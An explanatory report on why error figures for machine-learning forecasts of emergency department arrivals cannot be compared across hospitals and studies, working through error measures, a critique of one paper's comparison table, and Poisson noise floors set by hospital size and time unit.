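# Why the accuracy of machine-learning forecasts cannot be compared directly across hospitals and studies

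## What do hospital forecasting models predict, and how is their accuracy measured?

Hospitals must plan staffing and beds before they know how many patients will come. This is hardest in the emergency department (ED), which treats people who arrive without an appointment. Managers have long planned from past averages, the calendar and their own judgement. Since 1981, researchers have tried to improve on these methods with statistical forecasts and, increasingly, with machine learning, in which a program uses past records to estimate how an outcome depends on its inputs.

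Papers in this field typically report how large their forecast errors were, usually on the records of one hospital or one region. These errors can't be compared directly to find the best method. A 14% error at one hospital can reflect better forecasting than a 9% error at another, because hospitals differ in size, in how staff record a visit, in the people they serve and in who may use the data. Studies also differ in the period they test on and the simple methods they compare against.

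### Forecasts for a unit and forecasts for a patient

A demand forecast predicts a count for a whole unit, such as tomorrow's emergency department (ED) arrivals or the number of occupied beds at noon. *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting* (Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. The team, from Tampa, Florida, used records from a 20-bed academic ED with about 31,100 visits a year. Their models forecast daily visits for the next seven days because the department sets its staffing by the week.

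The forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast reaches, is seven days here. The right horizon and time unit depend on the decision the forecast supports. Daily totals are good enough for drawing up rotas, according to *Real-time forecasting of emergency department arrivals using prehospital data*, but a manager deciding when to call in extra staff needs to know what time of day most patients will arrive.

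A patient-level risk model estimates a patient's probability of an event, such as death, sepsis or a return to hospital. *Machine learning in patient flow* (El-Bouri, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes readmission within 30 days as a common target. One research group in the survey included only patients with heart failure and counted only readmissions for heart failure, since a broken leg three weeks later is unrelated to the first illness. A ward could use the probability of readmission to decide who gets an early follow-up appointment.

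Some studies forecast a yes-or-no outcome for a whole unit. *Forecasting Mortality Associated Emergency Department Crowding with LightGBM and Time Series Data* (Nevanlinna, Eidstø and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether a Finnish ED would spend three or more hours of the day above 90% occupancy, a level that earlier work at the same hospital had linked to more deaths within ten days. Because the outcome was yes or no, the team scored the forecast with the measures usually used for predictions about individual patients.

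Nevanlinna and colleagues trace emergency department forecasting back to a 1981 study that predicted walk-in attendance from calendar and weather data, and they count over 100 articles since. Their count comes from *An exhaustive review and analysis on applications of statistical forecasting* (Gul and Celik, 2020), which covers 102 papers, so the true number by 2025 was certainly higher. *Looking for the crystal ball in unscheduled care* (Shi, Rostami-Tabar and Gartner, 2025) found 156 papers on unplanned care of all kinds, including readmissions and emergency calls, even though its search covered only operational research and management science journals up to June 2023.

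### The methods

The same few families of methods come up again and again:

- A seasonal naive forecast repeats the count from the same point in the last cycle, so the forecast for next Tuesday is last Tuesday's count.
- Exponential smoothing averages past counts with weights that shrink as the counts get older, and the Holt–Winters version adds a trend and a repeating daily or weekly pattern.
- ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models predict from recent values and recent forecast errors; SARIMA adds a seasonal pattern and ARIMAX adds outside variables, such as the holidays, air pollution, temperature and humidity that Sun, Heng and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting daily attendances at an emergency department to aid resource planning*, used in Singapore.
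- Regression writes the count as a weighted sum of inputs, for example the weekday, the month and last week's arrivals.
- Boosted trees, with XGBoost and LightGBM as the usual software, consist of many small decision trees built in sequence, each one correcting the errors of the trees before it.
- Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of adjustable weights, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a type designed for sequences.
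- Pretrained time-series models are large neural networks that their developers have already trained on huge collections of other series, so that a hospital can get a forecast from its own history with little or no further fitting.

Older methods are still the most common in published studies. Among the time-series studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed, 38 used ARIMA, 19 used exponential smoothing and 16 used neural networks.

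### Training data, test data and baselines

To find out how well a model forecasts, researchers split their records into two parts. They fit the model on one, the training data, and measure its errors on the other, the test data. They use separate data because a flexible model can fit random variation in the training data, in which case its errors there are a poor guide to its errors on future days.

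In *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques*, Alenezi, Sameh and colleagues (2026) split their data once. They used hourly arrivals at an ED in Madinah, Saudi Arabia, from January to November 2024, fitting their models on the data up to 16 November and testing them on the remaining 14 days. Huang and colleagues instead fitted their models on 365 days of data and forecast the next seven, repeating the process a week later each time, for a total of 453 rounds. This is called rolling-origin evaluation. With either method, the test data must come after the training data. Using any information from the test period to fit the model is an error called leakage.

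A test error also needs to be compared with that of a baseline, a simple method that every other method must beat on the same test. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains why even a very crude baseline is worth including. If each value in a series is the previous value plus a random step, the best possible forecast is the most recent value, and any other method that appears to beat it has been lucky. The paper recommends the seasonal naive forecast as the minimum baseline for series with a clear seasonal pattern, which ED arrivals have.

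In Madinah, the seasonal naive forecast missed by an average of 4.89 patients an hour, and the best model, a form of regression, missed by 3.75. The model's error would be hard to interpret without the naive forecast's error for comparison. Many papers lack such a comparison. Shi and colleagues found a benchmark method of some kind in only 98 of the 156 papers they reviewed, and the otherwise careful Tampa study has no naive forecast among its five methods.

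### Measuring the error of a count

This example uses invented daily counts for one week at an ED. The baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which predicts each day's count to be the same as on that day the week before.

| Day | Last week | This week | Model's forecast | Model's miss | Baseline's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 115 | 125 | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| Tuesday | 108 | 100 | 106 | 6 | 8 |
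| Wednesday | 95 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 5 |
| Thursday | 102 | 96 | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| Friday | 98 | 110 | 102 | 8 | 12 |
| Saturday | 94 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 14 |
| Sunday | 90 | 89 | 89 | 0 | 1 |

Write F for the forecast, A for the actual count and n for the number of days. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average miss, ignoring its direction:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |F − A| = 35 / 7 = 5.0 patients

The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

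RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (F − A)²] = √(245 / 7) = 5.9 patients

The RMSE gives large misses more weight than the MAE does because it squares each miss. If the model had forecast 104 for Saturday, a miss of 24, the MAE would have risen from 5.0 to 7.0 and the RMSE from 5.9 to 10.1.

Both figures are in patients, so they are hard to judge without knowing the average demand. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent if demand averages 2,000 but looks poor if it averages 30. The MAE also doesn't show how much of the error was avoidable. Some error, called the noise floor, would remain even if the forecaster knew the true expected count.

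The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) tries to remove the scale by dividing each miss by that day's actual count:

MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |F − A| / A = 5.1%

A miss of ten patients adds more to the MAPE on a quiet Saturday (10/80, or 12.5%) than on a busy Monday (10/125, or 8%). As a result, forecasts that are too low can score better than forecasts of the true average. *Error measures* illustrates this with a die: always forecasting the average roll, 3.5, gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. A team that chooses its model by MAPE therefore has a reason to prefer forecasts that run low, which in an ED means too few staff.

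The Tampa group's ED has about 31,100 visits a year, or some 85 a day. The group's best MAE was 9.60, roughly 11% of that daily average, while the MAPE for the same forecasts was 13.82%. If the yearly figure holds for the whole test period, most of the gap probably arises because MAPE gives more weight to errors on quiet days, and there were many of those in the pandemic spring of 2020.

MAPE is also undefined when the actual count is zero, because it divides by that count. Daily ED arrivals are rarely zero, but hourly arrivals sometimes are, and in Madinah they ranged from 0 to 36. Some software skips those hours without warning. Some forecasters divide by the forecast instead of the actual count and still call the result a percentage error.

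The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average of forecast and actual:

sMAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |F − A| / [(F + A) / 2] = 5.0%

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is not fully symmetric. When the actual count is 10, a forecast of 9 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 has an error of 9.5%. When the actual count is zero, every forecast above zero has an error of 200%, whether it is 1 or 100.

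A relative error sidesteps percentages. It is the model's error divided by a baseline's error on the same test data, and a value below 1 means the model did better:

Relative MAE = MAE of model / MAE of baseline = 5.0 / 8.0 = 0.63

For the best model in Madinah, the same calculation gives 3.75 / 4.89, or 0.77. But a relative error doesn't measure how good the baseline was, so a model looks better when its baseline is easy to beat.

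Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a close relative, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), after showing that percentage measures turn infinite or undefined on quite ordinary data. MASE also divides by the error of a naive forecast, but takes that error from the training data, and the naive forecast in question repeats the previous value (here, yesterday's count):

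MASE = MAE on test data / MAE of the previous-value forecast on training data

Last week's day-to-day changes were 7, 13, 7, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 6.5. If that week is the training data, MASE = 5.0 / 6.5 = 0.77.

*Error measures* warns that people often mistakenly compute MASE's denominator on the test data instead of the training data. This week the previous-value forecast would have missed by 16.7 patients a day, which would give an incorrect MASE of 0.30. Using only one week of training data exaggerates the change in the score; a real study would have a year or more. Still, the same seven forecasts have scored 0.63, 0.77 and 0.30 against three versions of "the naive forecast", so a score is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't state which version it used.

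### Measuring a yes-or-no prediction

Patient-level models predict whether an event will happen, so they need other measures. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

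Suppose a model assigns readmission risks of 60% and 30% to two patients who later return to hospital, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three who stay well. Pairing each returning patient with each well patient gives six pairs. The model ranks the returning patient higher in five of them, all except the pair with risks of 30% and 40%, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If all five risks were divided by ten, it would still be 0.83, but the risks would add up to only 0.16 expected readmissions, when two of the five patients were readmitted. The change would worsen calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. A hospital that wants to offer follow-up to everyone above a fixed risk needs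 a model that is well calibrated and also ranks patients well.

### Two kinds of comparison

One of the two kinds of comparison in Huang and colleagues' paper is between methods on the same data. SARIMA missed by 9.60 patients a day, XGBoost by 9.61, LightGBM by 9.64, ARIMA by 10.54 and the LSTM by 12.01. All five forecast the same days at the same ED, so the differences come from the methods and from how the team set them up. In a statistical test, XGBoost did not differ significantly from SARIMA or LightGBM, while ARIMA and the LSTM were clearly worse. This sort of evidence can support a claim that one method beat another on the same data.

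That claim is about one ED. The LSTM ranked last of five models in the Tampa study, but in Madinah it was not significantly different from the best model. This may be partly because the Madinah network had nearly 7,000 hourly counts to train on, while the Tampa one had 365 daily counts each time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies published since 2020 and likewise found that no approach was consistently best.

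The other kind of comparison is between hospitals, as when a paper claims a lower error than another paper reports from a different hospital. The rest of this report examines the problems with such comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe MAPE as a measure that "allows comparison of forecast accuracy across EDs of different sizes", and they use it that way. Their LSTM had a MAPE of 17.27%, while Ming and colleagues had reported 4.87% for an LSTM forecasting daily arrivals elsewhere. The Tampa team suggest that their dataset may have been too small for deep learning.

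The Tampa team's LSTM may have been poorly trained, but that can hardly be the main reason for the gap between the two studies. SARIMA had the lowest MAPE of any method on the Tampa data, at 13.82%. An LSTM that matched it would have closed only about three and a half points of a gap of more than twelve. Unless a better-trained LSTM could have cut SARIMA's error by almost two thirds, most of the gap must come from differences in the hospital, the years, the inputs (Ming and colleagues also used weather, internet searches and stock prices) or the way each team ran its test, rather than from the choice of method.

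Nevanlinna and colleagues take the stricter view that MAE and RMSE are useful for comparing models on the same sample but don't transfer to other facilities. Yet they also compare their AUROC of 0.82 for crowded afternoons with the 0.73 that another study found for the National Early Warning Score, which clinicians use at the bedside to predict death in hospital. The two values are for different events, units of analysis and places.

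Silva reviewed seven studies of daily ED visits in *Predicting hospital emergency department visits accurately* and concluded that all the models were accurate, "with errors below 10%", but also noted that accuracy depended heavily on the size of the ED. *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting* describes an older study in which one team applied the same set of methods at three American hospitals and got a MAPE of 9% to 13%, depending on the hospital.

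## What goes wrong when published error figures are put in one table?

Many papers on hospital forecasting end with a table that puts the new method's error beside the errors of earlier papers. Porto and Fogliatto (2024) included such a table in *Enhanced forecasting of emergency department patient arrivals using feature engineering approach* (*BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*), and concluded that their results "surpass many existing studies in the literature". Their study was otherwise more careful than most. It also contains full results for every hospital and a survey of 33 earlier papers, which readers can use to check what the table compares.

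### The same methods at eleven hospitals

Porto and Fogliatto used daily arrival counts from 11 EDs with complete counts for 2014 to 2016. The data came from a public dataset that van der Linden, Longden and colleagues (2019) had assembled for *The use of an ‘acclimatisation’ heatwave measure to compare temperature-related demand*, a study of how hot weather affects EDs. Porto and Fogliatto accurately describe the 11 as EDs in Australia, the USA and the Netherlands, but seven are in Perth, three in The Hague and one in Sacramento.

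They tested six learning methods on each ED. XGBoost and LightGBM are the boosted trees described earlier, and a random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. The other three were a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a flexible curve to the inputs, a small neural network that works from recent counts (NNAR), and a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs (GLMNET). The inputs were the weekday, the month, the temperature and variables computed from the date, such as the week of the year. Computing new inputs from existing data is called "feature engineering", the term used in the paper's title.

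Porto and Fogliatto tested their forecasts using rolling-origin evaluation with five successive windows, first of 7 days each and then of 45, so the results cover 35 days at each ED in one case and 225 in the other. The errors are probably a little too low, because the inputs included the measured temperature on the day being forecast and the team appear to have chosen their input variables using all the data, including the test days. But this applies equally to all 11 EDs.

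These are the results for the 7-day windows. Each row gives the method with the lowest MAPE at that ED.

| ED | City | Arrivals a day | Best method | MAPE | RMSE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joondalup | Perth | 268 | SVM | 4.61% | 16.22 | 0.85 |
| Sir Charles Gairdner | Perth | 190 | XGBoost | 5.08% | 11.93 | 0.85 |
| Armadale | Perth | 166 | GLMNET | 5.48% | 11.44 | 0.77 |
| Royal Perth | Perth | 207 | XGBoost | 5.90% | 14.89 | 0.94 |
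| Rockingham | Perth | 146 | Random forest | 6.55% | 11.93 | 0.71 |
| Westeinde | The Hague | 139 | SVM | 8.18% | 13.71 | 0.76 |
| Princess Margaret (children) | Perth | 181 | NNAR | 9.58% | 18.32 | 0.67 |
| UC Davis | Sacramento | 197 | XGBoost | 9.90% | 24.14 | 0.90 |
| Bronovo | The Hague | 53 | NNAR | 13.64% | 8.28 | 0.61 |
| Antoniushove | The Hague | 54 | XGBoost | 19.15% | 8.13 | 0.89 |
| King Edward (women) | Perth | 36 | XGBoost | 21.37% | 7.03 | 0.50 |

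The arrival figures are the averages that van der Linden and colleagues give. The averages for The Hague and Sacramento cover a longer period, starting in 2009 or 2012.

XGBoost had the lowest MAPE at five EDs, and no other method had the lowest at more than two. But averaged over all 11 EDs, the six methods' MAPEs ranged only from 10.2% for XGBoost to 11.1% for the random forest. The differences between hospitals were much larger, with the lowest MAPE at each ranging from 4.61% to 21.37%. Even the worst method at Joondalup, with a MAPE of 5.09%, had a lower error than the best method at nine of the other ten EDs.

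Switching methods changed the average error by less than one percentage point, while switching hospitals could change it by more than sixteen. Results for the 45-day windows were similar, with errors ranging from 4.98% at Joondalup to 18.92% at King Edward. Size explains some of this difference, since random variation is larger in proportion to a small count, but not all of it. UC Davis and Sir Charles Gairdner are about equally busy, yet the error at UC Davis was almost twice as high.

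In an earlier study covered by the survey, Boyle and colleagues (2012) forecast monthly arrivals at 27 public hospitals in Queensland. Their MAPEs had a similar spread, from 7% to 25%.

### Five of the eleven in the comparison

In the comparison table, Porto and Fogliatto sort earlier papers into two groups by forecast horizon, 3 to 7 days and 8 to 45 days, and add their own results at the bottom of each. They list only five of their 11 EDs: Joondalup, Sir Charles Gairdner, Armadale, Royal Perth and Rockingham. These have the lowest MAPE of the 11, and all are in Perth. The table does not include the Dutch and American hospitals, which were the reason for calling the study international.

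Porto and Fogliatto don't explain why their table includes only five of the 11 EDs. The lowest 7-day MAPEs average 5.5% over those five and 9.9% over all 11. If the table had included the other six, Bronovo, Antoniushove and King Edward would have had errors above 12.20%, the highest figure for any earlier forecast of daily arrivals in the 3-to-7-day group. The methods, code and test were the same at all 11 EDs. A team with only Joondalup's data could have published these methods as among the best in the field, while a team with only King Edward's would probably have concluded that ED arrivals are hard to predict.

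The abstract also leaves out details about its error range, which it gives as a MAPE of 5.03% to 14.1% for XGBoost and NNAR at "nine out of the eleven" datasets. These are XGBoost's lowest and highest 7-day errors, excluding Antoniushove and King Edward.

The table also shows only the two best methods for each ED, picked after the test. At Rockingham they are the random forest (6.55%) and LightGBM (6.81%), and at Armadale they are GLMNET and the SVM. A hospital has to choose its method before it knows which will be most accurate. If Rockingham had chosen XGBoost, the best method overall, its error would have been 7.21%.

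### Hourly, weekly and monthly counts beside daily ones

The comparison table has columns for the horizon, the paper, the methods, the MAPE and the RMSE, but none for the time unit or for what the earlier authors counted. The survey in the same article records these details for most of the papers, and they differ a great deal.

Asheim and colleagues, who wrote *Real-time forecasting of emergency department arrivals using prehospital data*, forecast hourly counts, and so did Choudhury and Urena (2020). Khaldi and colleagues (2019) forecast weekly totals. Bergs and colleagues (2014) and Juang and colleagues (2017) forecast monthly totals, as did Jilani and colleagues (2019) for the longer of their two horizons. All of these appear beside Porto and Fogliatto's errors for daily counts:

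| Earlier paper | Forecast | Actual horizon | Group in the comparison table | Error listed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asheim and colleagues | Hourly arrivals, Norway | 1 to 3 hours | 3 to 7 days | MAPE 31–38% |
| Choudhury and Urena | Hourly arrivals, Iowa | 30 days | 3 to 7 days | RMSE 1.55–27.86 |
| Khaldi and colleagues | Weekly arrivals, Morocco | 1 week | 8 to 45 days | RMSE 52.86–149.23 |
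| Bergs and colleagues | Monthly arrivals, Belgium | 12 months | 8 to 45 days | MAPE 2.63–4.76% |
| Juang and colleagues | Monthly arrivals, Taiwan | 12 months | 8 to 45 days | MAPE 8.91% |
| Jilani and colleagues | Monthly arrivals, UK | 4 months | 8 to 45 days | MAPE 2.01–2.81% |

The time unit alone can change a percentage error severalfold. At an ED in Hefei, China, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got a MAPE of 8.81% with their best model for daily arrivals, but 44% and 49% with their two best models for hourly arrivals. Readers therefore can't conclude from the table that Bergs and colleagues, with errors under 5% for whole months, forecast better than Porto and Fogliatto did for single days at Rockingham, or that Asheim and colleagues forecast worse.

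These mismatches don't all favour Porto and Fogliatto. Their percentage errors look good next to the hourly rows and bad next to the monthly ones. Five of the 12 earlier papers in the 8-to-45-day group did not forecast daily counts, including Carvalho-Silva and colleagues (2018), who forecast weekly and monthly totals in Portugal.

Some rows don't concern ED arrivals. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2021) forecast occupancy, the number of patients present in the ED, one to four hours ahead, but the Cheng errors are in the 3-to-7-day group. Tello and colleagues (2022) titled their paper *Machine learning based forecast for the prediction of inpatient bed demand*, and Susnjak and Maddigan (2023) forecast demand at urgent care clinics.

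Other rows have the wrong horizon. The 3-to-7-day group includes forecasts for one and two days ahead and, in the Hefei study, 90 days ahead. In total, at least nine of the 19 earlier papers in that group forecast something other than arrivals or used a horizon outside the range.

A few numbers also change between the survey and the comparison table. For Asheim and colleagues, the survey gives MAPEs of 57%, 43% and 36% at one, two and three hours, but the table gives 31–38%. For Rocha and Rodrigues (2021), who forecast hourly and daily arrivals at a Portuguese hospital, the survey lists RMSEs from 4.7 to 28.4 across their best models and horizons. The table gives only 4.7 to 4.9, which a reader would naturally compare with the 11.44 patients a day at Armadale.

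Even at face value, several errors in the table are lower than Porto and Fogliatto's best. In the 3-to-7-day group, Jilani and colleagues have a MAPE of 3.03% and Tello and colleagues 3.34%, compared with 4.61% at Joondalup. The claim to "surpass many" is therefore literally true of the five EDs listed, but it is little evidence about the methods.

The lowest error in the survey is 0.49%, from Yucesan and colleagues (2018). It would come first in a table sorted by error, but it isn't in the comparison table. According to the survey, the team had no test set, so the figure measures how closely the model fitted the days it was trained on.

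Porto and Fogliatto's comparison also omits some of the most useful information in the earlier papers. Petsis and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting and Explaining Emergency Department Visits in a Public Hospital*, reported an MAE of 18.37 for their model at a Greek hospital and 29.38 for a baseline on the same data, which gives a relative MAE of 0.63. Porto and Fogliatto list only the model's MAPE of 6.5–6.91% and RMSE of 22.96–23.9. They also don't mention that this ED opens only on odd-numbered days.

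### RMSE depends on hospital size

Porto and Fogliatto justify comparing papers this way by stating that MAPE and RMSE "enable direct comparison since they are scale-independent". This is wrong for RMSE, which is measured in patients. If one hospital had twice as many arrivals as another every day, and its forecasts were also twice as high, its MAPE would be the same but its RMSE would be double.

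In their results, King Edward, Antoniushove and Bronovo have the three highest MAPEs of the 11 EDs and also the three lowest RMSEs. Ranked by RMSE, the women's hospital with 36 arrivals a day would have the best forecasts in the study. In a more extreme case from the survey, Xu and colleagues (2016) tested one method at a large and a small ED in Dalian, China. The RMSEs ranged from 5.33 to 147, while the MAPEs ranged only from 6.1% to 12.9%.

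RMSE is the only error listed for four of the earlier papers. Without the average number of arrivals and the time unit, readers cannot tell whether those papers did better or worse than Porto and Fogliatto.

MASE does not have this problem, and by this measure the hospitals rank in a different order again. King Edward, last by MAPE, ranks first because XGBoost's error there was half that of repeating yesterday's count. At Royal Perth, where the MAPE was a fairly good 5.90%, XGBoost's error was only 6% lower than that of repeating yesterday's count, and three of the six methods did no better than repeating it.

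That doesn't make King Edward the best-forecast hospital either. If its arrivals differ a lot between weekdays and weekends, yesterday's count is a poor forecast and easy to beat. The team also seems to have calculated MASE incorrectly. The training data are nearly the same in the 7-day and 45-day tests, so the denominator should be too. At Princess Margaret, XGBoost's MAPE was lower in the 45-day test than in the 7-day test (8.67% against 9.72%) and its RMSE was almost the same, yet its MASE was higher (0.87 against 0.71). This is hard to explain unless the team took the denominator from the test windows, the mistake described in *Error measures*.

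### How typical is this study?

Most studies in the field give readers less to check. Judging by the descriptions in Porto and Fogliatto's survey, 27 of the 33 earlier papers used data from a single ED. About 70% split their data into training and test sets, but only a third of those stated the proportions. Cross-validation (repeated testing on different parts of the data) was used in 24%, in some cases only to adjust the model. Most papers could not be reproduced because the data were closed and the code was hard or impossible to get.

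MAPE was the most common measure, used in 76% of the papers, followed by RMSE in 45% and MAE in 39%. Tables like Porto and Fogliatto's are so common partly because nearly every paper has a figure that looks comparable with the others.

The survey also reports that machine learning beat time-series and regression models in 75% of the studies. This is better evidence than the comparison table because each study compared its methods on the same data. Some caution is still warranted, since every paper that tried a hybrid of two methods found that the hybrid beat the time-series and regression models, and researchers who build a new hybrid have more reason to publish when it performs better.

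The review by Wang and colleagues, published in September 2026, suggests that the newer literature has many of the same gaps. Most of its 32 studies predict how long patients wait or stay rather than how many arrive:

| Feature | Studies out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Data from a single ED | 24 |
| Temporal validation (training on earlier data, testing on later data) | 9 |
| External validation at another hospital or region | 4 |
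| No information on whether data or code are available | 20 |

With only four external validations, there is little direct evidence of how these models' errors change at a new hospital. The studies also predicted different outcomes. Several predicted whether a patient would have a long stay in the ED, but Aldhoayan and colleagues defined "long" as more than six hours and Rahman and colleagues as more than four. Ricciardi and colleagues used a threshold of three hours, partly to make the numbers of long and short stays more even. Rahman and colleagues' accuracy of 84.94% and Ricciardi and colleagues' 74.88% are therefore for predictions of different events. Wang and colleagues conclude that this variety limits direct comparison of the models.

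Single-hospital studies have continued to appear in 2026, including the Madinah study by Alenezi and colleagues. Another, *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms* (2026), uses daily arrivals at one Australian hospital to compare XGBoost, an LSTM and a seasonal ARIMA model with outside variables. Comparing methods at one hospital is reasonable and may be the most useful approach for that hospital's managers. The problem arises when a later author copies the lowest error from each study into one table.

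Porto and Fogliatto made this unusually easy to avoid. Their counts are public, their code is online, and they ran the same procedure at all 11 EDs. Anyone with a new method can test it on the same days at the same hospitals, including King Edward, and compare the errors.

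## How much of the difference is only hospital size and time unit?

Even a perfect model would miss the patient count on most days, because nobody can predict exactly who will get hurt or fall ill. This remaining error, called the noise floor, depends mostly on the average count, so some of the gap in accuracy between hospitals would remain even if they all had perfect models. A reader can estimate the noise floor without knowing the forecasting method.

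### Deriving the noise floor

If each of a town's 36,500 people has a 1 in 365 chance of going to the ED on any given day, independently of everyone else, the expected number of arrivals per day is 36,500 / 365 = 100. The variance is the average squared distance between the actual and the expected count. Each person comes with probability p = 1/365 and adds p(1 − p) to the variance, for a total of 99.7. This is close to the mean because p is small. As the number of people grows and p shrinks, with the mean held fixed, the distribution of the count approaches a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, λ.

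Whitt and Zhang (2016), in *A Data-Driven Model of an Emergency Department*, give essentially this reason for expecting ED arrivals to be roughly Poisson: the arrivals come from the separate medical problems of many people who each rarely use the ED. λ can vary from day to day, for example by being higher on Mondays, as long as the forecaster knows by how much.

Suppose the forecaster knows λ and always forecasts it. The average squared miss is then the variance, λ, so

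RMSE = √λ

or 10 patients at an ED with 100 arrivals a day.

The MAE can be estimated by treating the Poisson distribution as a normal distribution (the bell curve), which it closely resembles when the mean is above about 20. *Forecasting emergency department arrivals using INGARCH models* (Reboredo, Barba-Queiruga and colleagues, 2023) uses the same threshold. In a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The standard deviation here is √λ, so the MAE is about 0.80 × √λ, or 8 patients.

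MAPE divides each miss by the actual count. Since that count is usually close to λ, dividing by λ instead changes little:

MAPE ≈ √(2/(πλ)) ≈ 0.80 / √λ

Sums of independent Poisson counts are also Poisson, so the same formulas work for weeks and months.

| ED | Time unit | Average count | RMSE floor | MAPE floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 arrivals a day | Day | 36 | 6.0 | 13.3% |
| 100 arrivals a day | Day | 100 | 10.0 | 8.0% |
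| 268 arrivals a day | Day | 268 | 16.4 | 4.9% |
| 100 arrivals a day | Hour | 4.2 | 2.0 | 39% (rough) |
| 100 arrivals a day | Week | 700 | 26.5 | 3.0% |
| 100 arrivals a day | 30-day month | 3,000 | 54.8 | 1.5% |

An ED with four times as many patients has half the percentage floor and twice the RMSE floor.

### Large hospitals look better on MAPE and small ones on RMSE

The first and third rows of the table match King Edward and Joondalup, the smallest and largest of the 11 EDs in the previous section. If both had perfect forecasts, Joondalup would have the lower MAPE (4.9% against 13.3%) and King Edward would have the lower RMSE (6.0 against 16.4). Their actual best MAPEs were 4.61% at Joondalup and 21.37% at King Edward, a difference of 16.8 percentage points. Size accounts for about half of that difference, because the MAPEs would differ by 8.4 points even with perfect forecasts.

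The same thing happens within one hospital when a team forecasts a subgroup of patients. *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms* reports a best MAE of 6.63 for all daily admissions and 3.77 for patients with major complexity. There are fewer patients with major complexity, so a forecast with the same percentage error would have a smaller MAE. The lower MAE therefore doesn't mean that complex cases are easier to predict.

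The clearest effect of size in Silva's review comes from Xu and colleagues' study of two EDs in Dalian, one with 40 visits a day and the other with 700. With the same method, the MAPE was 12.3% at the small ED and 6.5% at the large one. Silva suggests that patient flow in small hospitals is more random, which makes seasonal patterns harder to find. The small ED probably had the better forecasts despite its higher MAPE, because its error was close to its noise floor of 12.6%, about as low as it could be, while the large ED's error was more than twice its floor of 3.0%.

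Noise can also explain why outside variables such as the weather improved forecasts only at the larger EDs in the review. Suppose the weather moves expected arrivals up or down by 5%. At 40 visits a day, that is two patients, against random variation with a standard deviation of 6.3. Ignoring the weather would put the RMSE only 5% above the floor, a difference that would be hard to detect in most studies. At 700 visits a day, the effect is 35 patients and the standard deviation is 26.5, so ignoring the weather would put the RMSE 66% above the floor.

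### Hours, days and weeks

Going from daily to hourly counts divides the average by 24, which multiplies the percentage floor by √24, or about 4.9. *Real-time forecasting of emergency department arrivals using prehospital data* (Asheim et al., 2019) gives a typical MAPE of 10% for daily arrivals and around 50% for hourly ones, which is nearly the same ratio. Both figures match the floor for an ED with a little over 60 arrivals a day. The match is partly luck, since the figures don't come from a single hospital, but it shows that a fivefold difference can arise without any difference in method.

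The formula is inaccurate for hourly counts, though. At 100 arrivals a day, spread evenly, about 1.5% of hours have no arrivals, and MAPE is undefined for them. Skipping those hours and calculating MAPE exactly for the rest gives 56% for a forecaster who knows λ, not the 39% the formula gives. Because MAPE favours low forecasts, always forecasting three patients instead of the true average of 4.2 would cut it to 45%.

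Another way to judge forecasts of small counts is to check how often the actual count falls inside a predicted range. *The Challenge of Predicting Demand for Emergency Department Services* (McCarthy et al.) modelled hourly arrivals as Poisson and checked ranges that should contain the actual count 50% and 90% of the time.

Asheim and colleagues forecast arrivals for the next one, two and three hours at a Norwegian university hospital. They tested the forecasts on data from 2017, when the ED had 23,757 arrivals, or 2.7 an hour. The baseline model used the calendar and the number of recent arrivals, while the full model also used the times at which ambulances and other services had notified the ED of incoming patients.

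| Window | Average arrivals | Floor from the formula | Baseline MAPE | Full model MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.7 | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| 2 hours | 5.4 | 34% | 43% | 38% |
| 3 hours | 8.1 | 28% | 36% | 31% |

The floors are only rough at these counts, and the article doesn't state how the team handled windows with no arrivals. But chance alone would clearly produce most of the error in all three windows, so the model is probably good even though an error of 52% sounds terrible.

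The notification times also show that the floor depends on what the forecaster knows. The Poisson floor assumes no advance knowledge of individual patients. In Norway, the ED knew about 20% of its patients more than an hour before they arrived, and each extra patient on the way raised the expected arrivals in the next hour by 20%. The notifications helped most in busy hours. In hours when ten patients arrived, the full model's forecast was too low by less than two on average, compared with four without the notifications. MAPE barely reflects that gain because it gives so much weight to quiet hours, so Asheim and colleagues suggest reporting the error separately for quiet and busy periods.

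Adding days together lowers the percentage floor as fast as the formula predicts only if busy days don't cluster. They did cluster at Rambam Hospital in Haifa, Israel, where Whitt and Zhang studied 25 weeks of arrivals at the emergency internal medicine unit. Arrivals averaged 936 a week, so the standard deviation would have been about 31 if the weekly totals were Poisson, but it was 56. Part of the excess comes from one week with only 760 arrivals, which Whitt and Zhang could not explain, but the variance is still about twice the mean without that week. Forecasting the average every week would have missed by 4.5% on average, compared with a floor of 2.6%.

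### How much more do real arrivals vary?

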